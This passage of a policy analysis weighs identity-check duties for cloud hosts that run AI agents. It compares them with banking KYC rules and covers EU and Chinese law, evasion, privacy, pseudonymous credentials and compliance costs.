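Customers can avoid a threshold by splitting work among accounts. Cato compares this to structuring, in which bank customers break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 at which a bank must file a report. Congress made structuring a crime, and Cato describes what followed as a cat-and-mouse game. Splitting work would help less against a rule that hosts identify every account holder, because a customer would gain nothing by opening ten small accounts in the same name.

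The customer would need ten names, and false names are a more serious problem. Banks have checked identities for decades and still encounter convincing fakes. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists a November 2024 alert about fraudsters using deepfake media against financial institutions. A capable attacker could probably get past an ordinary sign-up check or take over a verified customer's account.

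An identity check can still slow such an attacker down. The attackers who prompted Order 13984 keep changing machines, and they would need a new convincing identity each time so that the host could not connect the new account to the old one. The delay might matter a good deal to a small criminal group but very little to a foreign intelligence service. No one who commented on the proposal seems to have measured the delay.

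Resellers add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security could not estimate how many foreign resellers US hosts have, because the hosts treat that information as a business secret. The November 2026 rule requires data centres to identify the companies behind intermediaries, but only for large amounts of computing power. Doing the same for a $5 server would cost more than the host earns from it.

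Several groups that commented on the 2024 proposal thought evasion would defeat it. The think tank ITIF shared the proposal's goal but called its solutions ineffective in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). The technology trade association CCIA (2024) also had serious doubts. i2Coalition cited a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which found that identity checks under Order 13984 would be unlikely to reduce foreign attackers' abuse of US infrastructure.

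That finding deserves some weight, because the committee had studied the same problem. But its members come from the industry that would have to do the checks, and it was judging a version that included national identification numbers, which the 2024 proposal dropped. i2Coalition's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer. The group pointed out that three years after the order, nobody had reliable data on which cloud products attackers used or how much identification would reduce the harm. The Bureau conceded that it could not count the attacks or put a dollar value on the rule's benefits.

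### Hosts in Europe and China

An operator who wants to avoid a US customer check can rent a machine abroad, so the effect of a US rule depends partly on what other countries require.

The European Union places no general duty on hosts comparable to the one in the 2024 proposal. Its Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect and check the details of traders who sell to consumers (Article 30). The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires companies that register domain names to keep accurate data on the holders and have procedures for verifying it (Article 28). Neither provision covers someone who only rents a server, although national laws may add duties.

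European authorities can order a host to hand over information about a particular customer, but Article 10 of the Digital Services Act limits such orders to information the host has already collected to provide its service. If the host asked only for an email address and a card number, the order can't obtain anything else.

Chinese law is much stricter. Article 21 of the Law on Combating Telecom and Online Fraud, in force since December 2022, requires providers of cloud services, server hosting and certain other services to obtain each customer's real identity and to refuse service to anyone who withholds it. Article 25 also requires internet companies to take reasonable care to detect and deal with customers who use hosting and similar services to support fraud.

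Chinese hosts have other duties when they supply agents. According to a Chinese-language legal article on Mondaq, a company that rents out computing power needs a telecommunications licence. Agents have no separate registration procedure and fall under a combination of older rules on algorithms, generated content and particular industries. Regulators may treat a company that supplies a harness, or only passes requests to someone else's model, as a generative AI provider with duties of its own, according to the article. The generative AI rules protect the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that offers a model only to customers abroad generally does not have to register it.

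Customers could therefore easily avoid a US-only duty by using European providers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, warned that foreign customers might move to less secure hosts elsewhere, which could increase malicious use. Others had told the Department that the threat of special measures would also drive customers away. An attacker who moves loses access to US machines, which they presumably had some reason to prefer. But the game studio in Lisbon might also move to avoid the paperwork, and US providers would lose its business.

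### What banking's numbers mean

Cato's case against KYC relies heavily on banking. Cato cites $59 billion in yearly compliance costs, 28 million reports on customers and only 275 investigations by the US tax agency. These figures come from *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a Cato article on the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires US banks to file such reports. Anthony took them from three other sources.

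The $59 billion comes from a June 2023 survey, Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance*, which covered 160 decision-makers at financial institutions in the United States and Canada. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, commissioned it. The survey estimated the cost of all "financial crime compliance", a broader category than Bank Secrecy Act compliance. Dividing that by the number of reports gives about $2,000 each, far too much for a form that a bank's software can largely fill in, so the total must include a great deal besides reporting.

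FinCEN received about 28 million reports in fiscal year 2025, most of which did not concern suspicious activity. Of these, 21.5 million were currency transaction reports, which banks file on cash transactions above $10,000, and 4.8 million were reports of suspicious activity. Another 1.8 million were declarations that Americans filed about their own foreign accounts.

The 275 investigations are an estimate. The IRS had not yet published its yearly data book, so Anthony averaged earlier years and assumed that its criminal investigators opened 2,631 cases. FinCEN reports that 11.7 percent of cases began with some Bank Secrecy Act filing, and that 89.3 percent of those began with a suspicious activity report:

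- 2,631 × 11.7 percent gives about 308 cases that began with a filing of any kind.
- 308 × 89.3 percent gives about 275 that began with a suspicious activity report.

Anthony appears to have used the smaller number for all filings. The Washington Times (2025) gives the actual number of investigations opened as 2,792, which makes the total about 327. This hardly weakens his argument, because 327 is still small relative to 28.7 million reports.

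The larger problem is that the figure counts only cases that *began* with a report, at one agency. Official statistics show much wider use of the reports in investigations. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* shows that investigators searched the reports in 94 percent of their cases, and that 88.6 percent of newly opened investigations had at least one filing connected with the main subject. According to FinCEN, the FBI arrested 5,957 people in cases "tied to" reports. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed personnel at six federal agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) and found that over 72 percent had used the reports to investigate crimes.

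These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because with over 20 million cash reports a year, many people who handle a lot of cash will have a filing in their name whether or not it helps an investigator. FinCEN also reports that 91 percent of the users it surveyed find the data valuable, but warns in a footnote that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. In ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), GAO explains that better evidence is missing because law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports or how the reports affect cases.

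Investigators never open most of the cash reports. According to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), GAO found that agencies accessed about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's search portal between 2014 and 2023. That figure understates their use because some agencies search their own copies, and only 2.5 million of 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025 went through the portal. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972, and GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation, to $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent. A threshold set in chips or operations would have the same weakness, since ordinary customers will use more computing power as it becomes cheaper.

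Cato's figures are strong evidence against making hosts send the government a report on every agent. They are little help in judging identification requirements, because none of them measures what happens when banks only verify customers and keep the files. Anthony's own article contains a hint that identification is useful. A former director of FinCEN told him that the FBI valued the data as a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address, which Anthony compared to a phone book. An investigator would want the same information from a host after an attack. Anthony would prefer that police get a warrant for records once they suspect a crime, and this would work for hosts too, provided that the records existed.

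### Names and workloads

Collecting a customer's name raises different privacy problems from inspecting what the customer runs. A copy of the travel agency owner's passport exposes only her, while reading her AI agent's emails also exposes her clients, none of whom agreed to a check.

The 2024 proposal's reports on training conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a problem that Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* also raised. The Center for Democracy & Technology considered the proposal's record-keeping duties compatible with the Act, though it thought the government might need a court order to obtain the logs of IP addresses. The Act's emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it would not cover routine reports on agents.

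The Act mainly restricts disclosure, so it wouldn't necessarily block a law that required hosts to look at customers' files. Such a law could conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, because a court might treat a host that searches on government orders as a government agent. Cato notes that the banking statute already lets the Treasury designate financial institutions as agents of the government, and fears that KYC rules for AI could do the same to AI companies.

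In the EU, Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor the information they store or actively look for signs of illegal activity. A duty to scan every customer's traffic for harmful agents would probably violate this rule, but a check at sign-up probably would not, since it examines the customer rather than the information. Hosts could still be required to act on a complaint about a particular machine, so the duties to preserve records and forward complaints could work in the EU as well.

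The 2024 proposal's exemption for hosts with abuse-detection programs would have moved hosts toward more intrusive monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology described the drawbacks of identifying customers and presented such programs as an alternative. Customers might then give up less personal information but have more of their activity watched. Whether that is better for privacy depends on how closely the host has to look, since counting the login attempts that leave a machine reveals much less than reading prompts.

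Cato gives an example in which inspecting requests alone doesn't work. A tester hired by a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang enter the same request to map the hospital's exposed services, and nobody can tell them apart without knowing more about them. Criminals would lie about themselves, as Cato argues, but a company that had verified the customer's name could check the customer's story with the hospital.

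### Leaks, researchers and anonymous speech

Any file of customers' identities can leak. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the 2024 proposal would make hosts an attractive target for the attackers it was meant to deter. It also objected to keeping foreign customers' data for two years after an account closes, which it called inconsistent with the EU's data protection law. That law requires companies in many circumstances to delete personal data they no longer use. The Department believed that the proposal was consistent with such laws, either because they did not protect the information or because an exemption applied.

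Hosts could end up holding Americans' documents in the same files. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought hosts would ask people to prove they were American with a US passport, a green card or perhaps a birth certificate, since foreigners can get driving licences. It overlooked that being in the US could by itself make someone a US person, so evidence of an American address might have been enough. But a foreign attacker can easily make a connection appear to come from the US, and a cautious host facing large fines would probably have asked for a passport anyway.

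A leak of records showing what customers do would be more dangerous than a leak of their names. Cato describes logs of cybersecurity work as a "honeypot", because together they would show which firms were testing which systems and where the weaknesses were. It expects researchers and journalists who know about such logs to stop asking how attacks work, or to move to foreign and open-weight tools. This objection is strongest against model providers, because they receive the questions. It would apply to hosts only if the law required them to record their customers' work as well as their names.

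A duty limited to names would still affect people who have good reasons to hide theirs. An exiled journalist might rent a server under a pseudonym to publish documents about her government, and run an agent that translates them. Under an identity rule, the host would know her name even if her readers didn't. A corrupt employee, a data breach or a court order could then expose her, and her family at home could suffer. The Center for Democracy & Technology described journalists and dissidents as especially vulnerable, and the Global Network Initiative warned of harm to civil society organisations and marginalised people around the world. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called the proposal a threat to free speech online.

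How many people this affects depends on the definition of a host. i2Coalition feared that the 2024 proposal could cover every blogging platform and perhaps virtual private networks, which many people use to protect their privacy. It said the Department should not make everyone get "a license to use the Internet". If the duty covered only people who rent a machine to run their own software, the journalist could publish on an ordinary blogging platform without a check. But she would lose control of the server, and the platform might give in to pressure that she would have resisted.

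### Proving a fact without giving a name

Hosts could reduce these risks by storing less. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the Department to require hosts to destroy proof of US status promptly after checking it. The 2024 proposal already let a host keep a description of a document instead of a copy, so a thief might learn that the host had seen a Portuguese passport but not get its photograph.

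Cryptography could allow a host to hold no name at all. A scheme for renting servers might work in four steps:

1. A bank or public authority that has already checked the customer's passport puts a signed digital credential on the customer's phone.
2. When the customer opens an account, the phone proves to the host that a trusted issuer has verified its owner. It also produces a pseudonym that is always the same at that host but different at every other.
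3. The host checks the proof and stores the pseudonym with the account.
4. If the customer's agent causes serious harm, a court can order the issuer, or a separate trustee, to reveal the name behind the pseudonym.

A breach at the host would then expose only pseudonyms, yet the host could still recognise a banned customer who came back. Some of the necessary technology is becoming available to the public. A 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet that lets them disclose selected facts and use pseudonyms. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity have similar aims for the checks that websites make on agents.

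The scheme moves part of the risk to the organisation that can reveal the names, which would become a target for thieves and governments. The exiled journalist would have to trust it. Using different pseudonyms at different hosts would also prevent hosts from matching their records on a customer who had spread an attack among them. A criminal could still borrow or buy someone else's phone. Companies are harder to handle than individuals, because a credential would have to show who owns and controls them, and owners change. The 2024 proposal would also have needed different wording, since it required hosts to collect each foreign customer's full legal name.

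These are reasons to test the method on a small scale first rather than dismiss it. It would be most useful for individuals renting cheap servers, who account for much of the privacy problem but little of the danger.

### What the checks would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the Bureau didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate assumed 25 providers. The high estimate assumed 1,837 because the Bureau added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers in a census category, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

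The Bureau assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check. It allowed about 20 minutes of an operations manager's time for each, at $118 an hour including overhead, or about $39 per account. Those account numbers may suit a small host, but they seem implausibly low for the four companies that the Bureau says dominate the market. The table applies the Bureau's cost estimates to a host that opens a million such accounts a year.

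| | Bureau's low estimate, per firm | Bureau's high estimate, per firm | Host with a million new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked each year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Staff hours for the checks | 33 | 330 | 330,000 |
| Cost of the checks | $3,894 | $38,940 | $38.9 million |
| Yearly program updates and certificate | $6,601 | $43,241 | $43,241 |
| Updates and certificate, per account | $66 | $43 | 4 cents |

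The large host would need about 165 full-time employees just for the checks. They would cost it more than half of the $71.5 million in the Bureau's high estimate for checks at all 1,837 firms. The Bureau probably counted too many firms and assumed far too few accounts at the largest ones, so its total is a poor guide to what any one company would pay.

No host of that size would check customers by hand, though. Suppose an automated check costs $2 and one customer in twenty needs a manager's attention at $39. Checking a million accounts would cost about $4 million. Both assumptions are invented, but they show that the cost depends mainly on how many honest customers fail the automated check. A stricter standard, or a rule that made hosts verify Americans too, would raise the cost.

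i2Coalition thought the Bureau's price was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks in which one KYC review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. At those prices, a million accounts would cost at least $500 million. But a bank's KYC review can involve a good deal more than a name and a document, so it is a poor match for a sign-up check on a game studio. It is a better guide to what a host might spend on tracing the owners of a large foreign company, which the November 2026 rule may require.

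Small hosts would pay more per customer because much of the work is the same whatever their size. By the Bureau's figures, a host with 100 new foreign accounts would first spend about $9,400 developing its program, then spend more on updates and certificates than on the checks themselves. Banks have the same problem. In regreport.info's *Report outlines key tools law enforcement using to follow, prosecute money laundering* (2020), GAO estimates that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018, and that the burden was generally heavier for smaller banks in proportion to their size. A US reseller that adopted its supplier's program would save some of the cost of writing its own, but would still spend as much time on customers.

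The $39 manual check also matters more for some servers than for others. If the student's server costs $5 a month, the check uses up nearly eight months' rent, and the host might stop accepting foreign customers like the student. The same check costs less than one hour's rent on the intruders' $40-an-hour GPU server. Hosts can therefore easily afford to check customers who rent GPUs, including those who run open-weight models. Cheap servers that run only a harness are the least profitable to check, and the customers who rent them can most easily move to a laptop.
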